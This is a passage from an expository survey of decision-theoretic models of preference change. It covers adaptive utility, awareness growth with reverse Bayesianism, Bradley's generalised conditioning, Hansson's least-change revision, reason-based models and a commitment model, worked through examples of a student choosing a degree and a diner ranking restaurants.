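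Duraj compares two versions of this model. In the one he calls "Evolving SEU" (for subjective expected utility), the agent's tastes may change in any way, but she correctly foresees how likely each change is and plans for it. "Gradual Learning" is a special case in which she has a fixed taste *v* and learns about it over time. With vₜ for her utility for immediate consumption in period *t*, and Fₜ for her information at that time,

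vₜ = E[v | Fₜ]

which is the condition behind the averaging test. In a single period the two versions are indistinguishable.

Duraj's example is a student who does not yet know what career she wants. She may turn down a finance internship, whose value depends heavily on what she turns out to like, and take a summer job that commits her to nothing. She would also want to keep her options open if she expected her tastes to change, so her choice doesn't show that she is learning about a fixed taste.

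The observer can separate these possibilities by looking at choices she makes in advance. Suppose she has to choose now between the ward and the laboratory, both for this year and for next year, with everything else the same. If she is only learning, her best estimate of next year's taste is this year's taste, so she must rank the two placements the same way both times. If she chooses the laboratory for this year and books the ward for next year, she is planning for a change of taste. Duraj proves a result that applies if she already fits Evolving SEU and is not indifferent between all consumption options. The Gradual Learning model then fits her choices exactly when she meets this requirement, is impatient, and satisfies a condition on how she trades off consumption between periods.

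Each choice combines present consumption with the value of the options it leaves for later, so the observer can also compare utilities across periods, but only partly. An agent whose wants all grew stronger at the same steady rate would choose exactly as a more patient agent with constant wants would. The Gradual Learning model identifies a unique discount factor (the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to the present one) only by assuming that her wants are not growing in this way.

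In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) developed the model that Duraj extends. They point out that a person's behaviour may seem to depend on her past choices only because those choices reveal lasting features of her utility. Someone who chose opera last month is more likely than average to choose it this month, even if last month's performance had no effect on her. An economist who wants to explain a growing love of opera first has to set aside this kind of persistence.

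These theorems assume ideal data. The observer knows how often the agent would choose each option after every possible history, and has seen her choose from many different sets of options. The agent must also foresee her own future accurately. People who come to love opera often did not expect to, so the choices they made in advance would not reveal the change.

### The price of redescribing outcomes

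Franz Dietrich and Christian List describe a general strategy for explaining away changes of taste. The analyst describes outcomes in enough detail that the person could have had one fixed ranking of them all along, then treats each apparent change of taste as the result of new information about which of these outcomes she will get. Stigler and Becker's treatment of fashion fits this pattern if we assume the fashionable person keeps track of which clothes currently bring distinction.

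An analyst who can add any detail to the description of outcomes can always find a fixed ranking that fits a change of taste. Suppose a man loved loud parties at twenty and hates them at fifty. If "a party at twenty" and "a party at fifty" are different outcomes, a single utility function can rank the first high and the second low, and by this account his tastes never changed. But the function only restates the change, so it doesn't predict how he will feel at sixty.

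Dietrich and List object that the strategy also requires the person to have beliefs and preferences about far too many outcomes. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 outcomes, and each further feature doubles the number. To keep the simple assumption that preferences are fixed, the analyst has to attribute an implausibly complicated mind to the person. He also has to show that her changes follow the rules of learning. The averaging test shows that some will not unless he redescribes the outcomes again.

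Bradley makes a related complaint about Stigler and Becker. To keep tastes constant, the analyst may have to suppose that the person's underlying beliefs changed. If he has no more evidence for that than for a change in her tastes, the supposition is just as ad hoc as the one it replaces.

This objection is strong against the example of the man with two kinds of party, but weaker against Stigler and Becker's account of heroin. They do introduce an unobserved stock and an inelastic demand for something nobody can buy directly. But they explain that an economist could estimate this elasticity from how users respond when input prices change, and the estimate could contradict their theory. Redescribing an outcome is justified when the new feature leads to testable predictions like this, and distinguishing the parties by date does not lead to any.

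Another objection is that if preferences are states of mind, they depend on the brain, so things that alter the brain can change preferences without teaching anyone anything. Heroin, brain damage and lack of sleep are obvious candidates. Growing up and pregnancy can have the same effect in healthy people.

Heroin is a less decisive example than it seems. Tolerance, which makes each dose less effective, is also a change in the body, and Stigler and Becker can count it as a loss of euphoric capital. Knowing that a drug acts on the brain is not enough to determine whether it has changed what the user wants or what he gets from a dose.

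Maturation is harder to explain as learning. A ten-year-old who finds romance tedious may know that she won't find it tedious at fifteen. If she were only learning about a fixed taste, this knowledge should already make romance attractive to her. Practice doesn't explain the change either, since the interest usually comes before the experience. An economist could say that she always wanted pleasure and that adolescence lets her get more of it from romance, but then "pleasure" just means whatever she likes at the time.

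### Are deeper values always fixed?

Nora_Ammann (2023) presses this last point in *1. Premise one* with the example of Garry, who set out to appreciate poetry and succeeded. She argues that it explains nothing to say Garry always valued pleasure and merely discovered that poetry is a good way to get it, because a theorist can postulate a deeper constant value behind any change. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure would not help us predict whether he will take to jazz. She adds that such abstract descriptions make it harder for people to reason about what they value. A friend who talks about particular poems gives Garry a better idea of what he might come to care about than one who calls poetry an effective source of pleasure.

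She grants that some changes are shallow, as when someone loses interest in a box after learning that it holds no chocolates. She counts a change as real only if the person could have ended up with different values. In her example, a child who finds all violence atrocious might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to think that the state needs a monopoly of force to keep the peace.

Someone might reply that the child's adult values were latent all along. Ammann asks whether the outcome was already settled. If it was, and we could not tell which values the child had, then positing latent values does not help us predict them. If it depended on what the child would go through, then the child's values were not yet fixed, and growing up changed them.

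The first half of this reply is too quick, because a latent taste can be real even if nobody can predict it. The student's taste for ward work may be like this before she enters a hospital. Adaptive utility assumes that such tastes exist, and it still makes predictions, because the averaging test limits how her values can be expected to change. The second half is more persuasive. A child's horror of violence need not determine which political view she will reach, and if it doesn't, she had no utility function covering both views to discover.

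Ammann's main argument is more general. People have limited minds and start life with an incomplete picture of the world, so they eventually meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. She concludes that they can only acquire an attitude by changing their values. This does not always follow, because someone who cares about pain can judge a new anaesthetic by that existing standard. The argument succeeds where a person's existing values would permit several answers, and how often this happens is an empirical question about people.

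### Whether changing tastes can explain anything at all

Critics accuse Stigler and Becker of explaining too much, and the two make the same charge in return. An economist who may posit a new taste whenever behaviour changes can explain anything that happens. Stigler and Becker call assumptions about unstable tastes a crutch for economists whose analysis has broken down, and say that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom". Explanations by prices and incomes, by contrast, have to respect general results, such as the rule that people buy less of something when it costs more.

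This is a good reason to look for a change in costs or information first, but it does not show that tastes never change. Stigler and Becker show only that constant tastes can account for some behaviour that seemed to require changing ones. They also admit they cannot say why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is a problem for the claim that everyone's tastes are much the same.

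Their complaint also applies to unobserved stocks and commodities, which an economist can invent as freely as changes of taste. An explanation of either kind is better if it rules out something that might have happened. The claim that puberty changes what people want does this, since it implies that children who mature late will acquire the new interests late, however much they have heard about them. So does the claim that fashion is a contest for distinction, since it implies that people won't follow fashions in things others can't see, such as the pistons in an engine. Saying only that the public grew tired of wide trousers rules out nothing, because the same could have been said of narrow ones if they had gone out of fashion instead.

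## Learning of possibilities that the analysis left out

A student who doesn't know how much she would enjoy ward work can list it among her possible careers and assign probabilities to the values it might have for her, but she can't do this for a career she has never thought of. Decision theorists call it awareness growth when someone starts to consider an act, state or outcome she had not thought of before. This growth can reverse her choice even if she keeps all her old utilities.

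### Why conditioning cannot add to the list

Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule both redistribute probability over a list of possibilities fixed in advance. Neither rule can raise the probability of a possibility missing from the list, because it had none to begin with.

Listing the possibility with a probability of zero doesn't help, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but assigned zero probability to a link between them, so conditioning could not have led them to the truth.

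### New acts, states and outcomes

Suppose the student thinks she is equally likely to be suited or unsuited to clinical work, and then hears of a joint first year in medicine and physics. By the end of the year she would know whether she was suited, and she could then continue with either subject. The joint year is a new act, but it leads only to outcomes she has already valued, so the analyst only has to add a row to the table. It has an expected utility of 8, the same as a free test of whether she is suited, so she chooses it over physics (6) and medicine (5).

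She could also learn of a new state. Suppose instead that she knows she is suited to medicine and that no joint year is on offer. The medical school will send her to train either in the city, which would give medicine a utility of 10, or on the coast, which would give it a utility of 4. She thinks these equally likely, so medicine has an expected utility of 7 and she prefers it to physics. Then she reads that the school might lose its licence before it places anyone, in which case she would have to leave without a degree. She already gives that outcome a utility of 0, but her table had no state in which the school lost its licence.

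She has to do more when she learns of a new outcome. If she hears that some doctors spend their winters at Antarctic research stations, her utility function has no number for that life, and she has to form a preference. If she is indifferent between training in the city for certain and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of the Antarctic post and a 1/6 chance of no degree, the post is worth 12. Her scale now extends above its old maximum, but the old numbers haven't changed.

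New acts and outcomes usually create new states. Karni and Vierø define a state as a full specification of what each act would lead to, so two acts and two outcomes give four states. Adding a third outcome raises the number to nine. Adding a third act instead raises it from four to eight, because each of the four states splits in two according to the new act's outcome.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Karni and Vierø's rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, is that awareness growth should leave the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities as they were. With P for the probabilities before the discovery and P₊ for those after it,

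P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the student gives the loss of the licence a probability of 0.2, the two placements share the remaining 0.8 equally:

| | City | Coast | Licence lost | Expected utility of medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of medicine | 10 | 4 | 0 | |
| Probability before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 7 |
| Probability after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.6 |

She now prefers physics, which is still worth 6. The rule gets its name because it runs conditioning backwards. If she later learned that the licence was safe, she would rule out the third state and return to probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for the other two.

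The argument for the rule rests on an axiom about preferences. If two acts have the same result in every new state, the student must rank them as she did before she thought of those states. She used to be indifferent between a bet that wins a prize if she is sent to the city and one that wins the same prize if she is sent to the coast. Both bets lose if the school closes, so she should still be indifferent between them, and she must therefore still consider the two placements equally probable.

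A second axiom requires her to rank lotteries over the old outcomes as she did before, so her new utility function agrees with the old one wherever the old one was defined. The theorem therefore assumes that old utilities stay the same after a discovery, and it gives no evidence that people's utilities do.

The rule also does not determine the probability of the new state. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the student still lacks the probability she needs to make her choice. She should switch to physics if the probability that the school loses its licence is above one seventh, and stay with medicine if it is below.

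### Bradley's rule for desirabilities

Bradley extends the idea from beliefs to wants. As Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, quotes him, a person who discovers a possibility that excludes the old ones should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". If O is the claim that one of the old possibilities is true, this means

P₊(A | O) = P(A) and Des₊(A | O) = Des(A)

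Supposing that the school keeps its licence, the student should still value medicine at 7 and physics at 6. She now prefers physics overall, but she still prefers medicine on that supposition.

Bradley has a different rule for discoveries that only divide an old possibility into finer ones. He argues that a person who finds that her categories were too coarse has no reason to change her attitude to the coarse categories themselves. Suppose the student valued city training at 10 and then realises that it may or may not involve night shifts. By Bradley's rule, the probability-weighted average value of the two versions must still be 10. But she may find that city training is worth 9 without night shifts and 5 with them, and no weighted average of 9 and 5 equals 10. It seems reasonable for her to conclude that she had overrated city training because she hadn't thought about the nights. The rule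 is more plausible when the new distinction doesn't draw her attention to anything she cares about.

### When the discovery is itself evidence

Beliefs raise a similar problem. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility that had not occurred to him. The suggestion lowers the ratio of his probability that they are having an affair to his probability that they are just warm friends, and this change does not seem irrational.

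Suppose he first gave an affair a probability of 0.8, warm friendship 0.1 and mere acquaintance 0.1. He then gives the party 0.5 and halves his other probabilities. Since he thinks a party is something warm friends would plan, friendship now has a probability of 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and an affair has 0.4. But given that there is no party, an affair still has a probability of 0.8. So part of the rule still holds in this case, namely that his probabilities given the old explanations are unchanged.

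Steele and Stefánsson's next example removes even that. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that its language could be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. You have only divided the old possibilities more finely, so supposing that one of them is true rules nothing out. Your probabilities have therefore changed even on that supposition.

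Bradley would divide such cases into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the possibility and keeps the old ratios, then revises those ratios through further inference. Steele and Stefánsson object that no new evidence arrives to explain the second step. Even if the division is legitimate, it saves the rule by confining it to an intermediate stage. The filmgoer wants to know what to believe once she has thought the matter through, and she can no longer use the rule to work that out.

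Mahtani objects that the rule can conflict with itself. You are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you keep the ratio of "the landlord" to "Bob", those two probabilities must stay equal. If you also keep the ratio of "the landlord" to "a tenant", both of those must stay at 0.5. Bob then has a probability of 0.5 too, so the other tenant has a probability of zero.

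The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equal, perhaps at 0.4 each, and let the probability of "a tenant" rise to 0.6. Now suppose you are about to toss a fair coin that you think has a lion on its tails side, and you learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. The old probabilities have the same structure, with heads, tails and the lion corresponding to the landlord, "a tenant" and Bob. But heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each, and only the lion should lose probability. No rule that uses only the old probabilities can give both answers.

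Mahtani concludes that people already had attitudes to the possibilities they had overlooked. For example, a first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be less surprised to learn of another tenant than an old friend of the household would be. Bradley doubts that such dispositions can justify a belief. A person who has never heard of quetzals may be disposed to bet at even odds that they can fly, but this disposition gives her no reason to believe that the chances are even.

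Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead separates two tasks. A person must work out how the old possibilities fit into the new list before she decides which ratios to keep. This removes the contradiction, because the other tenant is an addition to the list and Stonehenge is a subdivision of tails. But she has to know something about flats and coins to tell the two cases apart.

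Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the ratio rule still holds when the discovery is irrelevant to the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. If the medical school's licence is at risk because of a dispute over fees, the student has no reason to favour one placement over the other, and 0.4 each is right. If the licence is at risk because inspectors are worried about the city hospital, she might reasonably move to 0.3 for the city and 0.5 for the coast. A discovery can also eliminate an old possibility, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original theorem to allow for this. The rule is best treated as a default that a person should drop when she can say why the discovery bears on the relative probabilities.

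### Learning what follows from what one knows

A person can also consider every possibility but fail to see how they are connected. Suppose the student knows that medicine takes five years and that her grant lasts for four, but hasn't noticed that the grant will run out before she finishes. When she notices, medicine becomes less attractive to her, though she has learned no new fact about the course or the grant. Conditioning cannot represent this step because it assumes that she already sees everything her beliefs imply.

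In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026) distinguish learning an event, which rules out some states, from learning that one statement implies another, which need not rule out any. They use bets to detect which implications a person believes. Someone who thinks that A implies B will pay no more for a bet that pays out if A or B is true than for one that pays out only if B is true.

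Their main example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about Linda, a former philosophy student who was active in political causes. In it 85% of subjects ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". They may have read the shorter statement as meaning that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. Suppose someone who reads it this way can choose between two acts:

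- The first pays 4 if "Linda is a bank teller" is true and 2 if "Linda is not a bank teller" is true.
- The second pays 3 if either "Linda is a bank teller" or the longer statement is true, and 1 if "Linda is not a bank teller" is true.

The first act pays 1 more whatever Linda does. But on this reading, if Linda is a feminist bank teller, both "Linda is not a bank teller" and the longer statement count as true. The first act then seems to pay 2, while the second might pay 3, so someone who thinks this case likely could choose the second. Once she realises that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller, she should switch to the first act, even though she has learned nothing about Linda and wants money as much as before.

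Such mistakes can persist. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin describe a voting experiment, adapted from one by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa, in which the true colour is red or blue with equal probability. The subject sees a signal that is right two thirds of the time, then votes along with two computers that know the colour. Both computers vote red if the colour is red, but if it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and red otherwise. The subject wins $20 if the majority is right. Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, which happens only if the colour is blue, so she can never do worse by voting blue, even after a red signal. Yet 80% of subjects did not vote this way consistently, even after 40 rounds.

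A fixed utility function can explain why someone changes her choice after noticing an implication she had missed, provided that the analyst allows for mistakes in her earlier decision table. An observer who assumes that people see every implication will misread the new choice as a change in taste or a response to hidden evidence.

### Planning with an incomplete list

An analyst who knows that the list may be incomplete can reserve some probability for "something else". Before she hears about the licence, the student might set aside 0.1 and give each placement 0.45. If the unnamed outcome has a utility of *u*, medicine has an expected utility of 6.3 + 0.1*u*. If physics has no unlisted outcomes, its expected utility stays at 6, and she should still choose medicine unless *u* is below −3, which would be worse than any outcome she has thought of, since none of those is below 0.

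Karni and Vierø (2016) develop a theory in which people assign a probability to discovering unknown outcomes and a utility to outcomes they cannot describe. Both the probability and the utility are hard to justify. Steele and Stefánsson report that the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base the probability on how often the person has overlooked things before. This helps someone with a long record of similar decisions, but a student choosing her first career has none. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that "something else" is well defined for the person using it, since she would need some grasp of all the possibilities to know what was left over. They allow that people can have beliefs about vague propositions, but see no proof that rationality requires a belief about this one.

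She can also keep her options open. Suppose the joint first year is available after all, but reduces the value of her outcome by 0.5 because it delays her career. Let *q* be the probability that something she has not thought of will make medicine worthless to her, and suppose she would find out during that year and could still switch to physics. Committing to medicine now is worth 7(1 − *q*), while the joint year is worth 7(1 − *q*) + 6*q* − 0.5. The joint year is better than committing to medicine if *q* is above 1/12, and better than committing to physics if *q* is below 1/2, so she needs only a rough estimate of *q* to make this choice.

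This preference for flexibility is worth acting on only if the surprise comes while she can still switch and leaves the other option intact. If the discovery also ruined physics, she would have nothing to switch to. She also has to decide which options to keep open, and she can choose only from those she has thought of.

Since no plan can cover everything, the analyst must also be ready to reopen the list of possibilities. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can fully model. When the student's tree grows, she can keep her old utilities where the discovery gives her no reason to doubt them, keep the old ratios where the discovery is irrelevant to them, and reassess the rest. But this doesn't help with a choice she can no longer undo. She also has to watch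 which discoveries prompt her to reopen the list, because if she does so only when she dislikes the result, she can keep adding possibilities until the analysis supports what she already wanted to do.

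## Models of change in basic preferences

*Preference Change* (Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, 2015) describes a smoker who cares more about a peaceful and healthy life than about cigarettes. She quits for her health and because her friends nag her, though she still craves a cigarette. After some months the craving turns into an aversion. Her decision to quit followed from other things she wanted and believed, but the aversion doesn't seem to follow from anything else she wants or has learned.

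Some economists would look for a hidden cost or discovery behind the aversion. If we accept it as a change in a basic preference, we still need to know what else should change with it. A student who comes to enjoy working with patients should think better of medical school, but she has no obvious reason to think worse of physics as a subject. Richard Bradley and Sven Ove Hansson each proposed a rule for working out these consequences. Later models also offer explanations of why a preference changes.

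### Bradley's generalised conditioning

Bradley's model uses the desirabilities of Jeffrey's decision theory, which he interprets as the value of news. A proposition certain to be true is not news, so it usually has a desirability of 0, and welcome news has a positive desirability.

The model starts from a partition of the possibilities into A₁, A₂ and so on. An experience changes their probabilities, their desirabilities or both. Let *p* and *v* be the person's old probabilities and desirabilities, and *q* and *w* her new ones. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives two equations for any proposition *X*:

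w(X) = Σᵢ [v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · q(Aᵢ | X)

q(X) = Σᵢ p(X | Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ)

Here XAᵢ means that *X* and Aᵢ are both true. The second equation is Jeffrey's rule for beliefs. The first equation takes each way *X* could be true, adjusts its old desirability by the change in the desirability of Aᵢ, and then averages the results using the new probabilities.

The rule assumes that conditional desirabilities stay the same. With *T* for a proposition that is certain to be true, the conditional desirability of *X* given *A* is

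v(X | A) = v(XA) − v(A) + v(T)

If v(T) is 0, this is the value *X* adds once *A* is given. For example, if a sunny picnic is worth 9 and the news of sun alone is worth 4, the picnic is worth 5 given sun.

Suppose the student thinks she is equally likely to study medicine or physics. Medicine would give her an 80% chance of a job with patients. Physics would give her a 20% chance, since some physicists work in radiotherapy. At first she dislikes the idea of working with patients, so a job with them has a desirability of −2 and a job without them has 2. Then a summer on a hospital ward raises the desirability of patient work by 6 units relative to other work.

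Because propositions that are certain stay at 0 on the scale, this single shift must appear as two changes. The desirability of a job with patients rises by 3, to 1, and that of a job without them falls by 3, to −1. She may think no worse of laboratory work than before, but learning that she will never work with patients would now be bad news.

| | Probability | Desirability before | Desirability after |
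|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, with patients | 0.4 | −1 | 2 |
| Medicine, without patients | 0.1 | −2 | −5 |
| Physics, with patients | 0.1 | −6 | −3 |
| Physics, without patients | 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Medicine overall** | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| **Physics overall** | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

Her beliefs have not changed, so we can use a simpler form of the first equation, which Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives for pure changes of preference:

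w(X) = v(X) + Σᵢ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · p(Aᵢ | X)

For medicine this is −1.2 + 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. For physics it is 1.2 + 3 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.6. The student used to prefer physics and now prefers medicine, but her conditional preferences are the same as before. She would rather have studied medicine if she is going to work with patients and physics if she is not, by a margin of 5 in either case.

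Bradley proves that a person whose conditional preferences stay the same in this way must revise her attitudes by generalised conditioning to remain consistent. The proof relies on the axioms of Jeffrey's theory and a technical assumption about the range of her desirabilities.

An experience can also change conditional preferences. Bradley mentions someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. This may affect much more than her opinion about where the snake is. The summer on the ward could have a similar effect if the student met some radiotherapy physicists and came to admire them. She might then no longer prefer a medical degree, even supposing that she will work with patients.

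The analyst could represent this with a partition of all four combinations of course and job. But he would then have to supply a new desirability for each combination, leaving less to be calculated from the rule. Grüne-Yanoff reports Bradley's result that any change from one consistent set of attitudes to another fits the rule for some partition. So the rule excludes a change only if we already have reason to think that a particular partition captures everything the experience affected directly.

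### Hansson's least change

Hansson's 1995 model represents a ranking as a set of ordered pairs, such as "medicine over physics", and does not need numerical desirabilities. Hansson based it on the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In that theory, someone who accepts a new belief gives up only as many old beliefs as she must to stay consistent.

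In Hansson's model, a person can acquire or lose a preference, and options can enter or leave her ranking. Her new ranking must reflect the change, be consistent, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old one. Hansson represents someone who has not made up her mind with several rankings, and counts her as holding a preference only if all of them include it. If the student has not decided whether she prefers training in the city or on the coast, one ranking can put the city first and another the coast. When she settles on the city, the second ranking has to change. If she later loses that preference, at least one ranking must stop including it.

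Grüne-Yanoff illustrates reordering with a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the food again, she prefers the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. She can't just add this preference to the others, because her preferences would then run in a circle. Three strict rankings include the new preference:

| New ranking, best first | Old comparisons reversed |
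|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

The principle of least change excludes the last ranking but leaves the other two tied. The diner has to stop preferring either Afghan to Bangladeshi or Bangladeshi to Chinese, and both options change the same number of preferences.

Hansson therefore adds a priority among preferences. As Strohmaier and Messerli explain in *Preference Change*, an experience can "loosen" some options, and comparisons involving those options change first. If the diner has discovered how good the Chinese restaurant is, she should move it to the top and keep her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi. If the Afghan restaurant has disappointed her, she should move it to the bottom and keep her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese.

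Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, express the priority as a ranking of the comparisons. Suppose the diner ranks "Afghan over Bangladeshi" above "Bangladeshi over Chinese". She starts from her new preference for Chinese over Afghan, adds the first comparison, and then rejects the second because it would complete a circle. If she ranks the two comparisons equally, she gives up both and keeps only the new preference. Haret and Wallner also prove a converse, that anyone who revises her preferences in line with their general principles acts as if she had such a ranking.

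Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing as little as possible:

- Revising preferences takes effort, both to work out what has to change and to give up an old preference.
- An old preference may preserve the results of reasoning that the person has since forgotten.
- People need some stability in what they want to carry out long plans and keep a sense of who they are.

These are good reasons not to change preferences needlessly, at least if preferences are states of mind and not just summaries of choices. But they don't support counting every comparison equally, since it may be harder to give up one deep attachment than three faint ones.

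### Does Bradley's rule need a measure of least change?

Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's rule has no measure of how similar the new preferences are to the old ones. If the three restaurants form the partition, the diner must give each of them a new desirability before she can apply the rule. But she wanted to know where the Bangladeshi restaurant should now rank. The rule allows any of the three rankings, including the one that needlessly reverses all her old preferences.

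He considers two ways to supply the missing measure. One is to count how many options change in desirability. This works for three restaurants, but suppose there is a fourth that the diner likes least. She could accommodate her new preference by moving the Afghan restaurant from first place to last. This changes the desirability of only one option, so it counts as one of the smallest possible changes, even though it reverses three comparisons when reversing two would have been enough.

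The other way to measure a change in preferences is to add up how far the desirabilities move. If the three restaurants are equally spaced on the scale before and after the change, all three new rankings are equally far from the old one, so this measure doesn't exclude the complete reversal. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting comparisons is more natural.

This objection is strongest when the diner knows only that she now prefers one restaurant to another. If she also knows that Chinese food has become much more attractive to her and that her opinion of the other two has not changed, she can specify the new desirabilities directly. Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges that Bradley designed his model for richer information than a single reversed preference.

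Hansson's model also does not fully determine how the diner should revise her preferences unless she supplies a priority. And the smallest change is not always the most reasonable. Grüne-Yanoff imagines that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef. If the diner comes to prefer Chinese food to the food at one of these restaurants, she may have a reason to prefer it to the food at the other too, and so to adopt the ranking that reverses all three comparisons. He admits that Hansson's model cannot easily represent this kind of reason.

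Hansson's model also doesn't represent how preferences and beliefs interact, as Cadilhac and colleagues point out. The student's new liking for work with patients affects her view of medicine because she believes that medicine leads to such work. Bradley's rule includes that belief, so it can determine how much her view of medicine should change. Hansson's model can only rearrange her ranking after she has reversed some comparison in it.

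### Dietrich and List's reason-based model

Franz Dietrich and Christian List propose a model of why a person's preferences change. In the model, options have properties, and at any time only some of these properties are salient, meaning that they motivate the person. A fixed "weighing relation" ranks sets of properties. At a given time, the person prefers one option to another when its set of salient properties ranks higher.

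Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with three university courses. Medicine has a great professor, physics has a lot of mathematics, and biology has neither. The weighing relation puts the two properties together first, followed by the professor alone, the mathematics alone, and neither. The student's preferences then depend on which properties are salient to her:

| Salient properties | Ranking of the courses |
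|---|---|
| Professor and mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Professor only | Medicine, then physics and biology equally |
| Mathematics only | Physics, then medicine and biology equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

If both properties motivate her at first and the professor then stops mattering to her, she switches from medicine to physics. She has learned nothing new about the courses, and the weighing relation has not changed.

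This weighing relation can produce only four of the 13 possible rankings of three options, counting those with ties. It cannot rank physics first, medicine second and biology third, as we would expect from a student who still cares about both properties but has come to care more about mathematics than about the professor. It also cannot put biology above either of the other courses, however much she comes to dislike mathematics.

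Strohmaier and Messerli give an even clearer case. Suppose a student's weighing relation ranks the professor alone first, neither property second, both properties third and mathematics alone last. She will never prefer physics to medicine, whichever properties are salient. If she becomes an enthusiastic mathematician, her weighing relation must have changed, and the model does not describe such changes. Strohmaier and Messerli see no principle of rationality that forbids these changes, and they doubt that any psychological law does.

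Dietrich and List could reply that some other property, such as the elegance of proofs, has become salient to her. This might be true, but the analyst would need independent evidence for it. Otherwise he could explain any change by adding a property. Dietrich and List themselves object that an economist can keep tastes constant in a similar way, by adding detail to the outcomes.

Strohmaier and Messerli also argue that the model does not describe changes in basic preferences. The weighing relation is much like a preference, and Dietrich and List came to describe it as one. The student's preferences between courses follow from this relation, so they are not basic. That seems right, but her preferences can still change without any change in her beliefs. The model therefore allows derived preferences to change through a shift in what motivates a person, a possibility that ordinary decision theory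 leaves out.

### The commitment model

Strohmaier and Messerli propose a model to explain why the same experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. In one example, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die. They already knew that patients die and roughly how it would feel to see it, so they learn nothing relevant about either subject. Doyle then switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine.

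This is because Paris is more committed to her preference. Commitment is how hard a preference is to change, which is different from how strong it is. A fickle lover may want someone desperately and lose interest within days. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to $1,000, but it might take a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

In this model, an experience suggests one or more new preferences and has an intensity. In the example, the experience suggests preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6 and Paris's is 8, so only Doyle changes his mind.

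A person may have to give up several preferences to accept a new one. The model first looks at all the consistent rankings that include what the experience suggests, and selects the one that breaks the smallest total of commitments. The person adopts this ranking only if the experience is intense enough:

intensity of the experience > sum of the commitments it would break

Suppose the diner prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi with a commitment of 2, Bangladeshi to Chinese with a commitment of 5, and Afghan to Chinese with a commitment of 4. A meal then suggests that Chinese is better than Afghan. Moving Afghan to the bottom of her ranking would break the commitments of 2 and 4, for a total of 6. Moving Chinese to the top would break the commitments of 4 and 5, for a total of 9. If the meal has an intensity of 7, she moves Afghan to the bottom.

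Her commitments thus supply the priority that Hansson's model requires, though in his model it comes with the experience rather than from the person. If the meal had an intensity of only 5, her other preferences would keep her from changing her ranking, even though 5 is more than her commitment to preferring Afghan to Chinese.

### Do intensity and commitment share a scale?

Comparing 7 with 6 makes sense only if we can measure experiences and commitments in the same units. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that we already make such comparisons, since we understand what it means to say that Hamlet's grief was too great for his attachment to company to withstand. They suggest estimating an experience's intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and acknowledge that the model needs further empirical study.

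The Hamlet example gives these models less support than they need. Our only reason for saying that his grief overcame his sociability may be that he stopped being sociable. Similarly, if we infer that Doyle's commitment is below 7 and Paris's is above it only because he switched and she did not, the numbers merely restate what happened. To avoid this, we would have to measure their commitments in some other way, or estimate them from earlier experiences and use those estimates to predict the effects of later ones.

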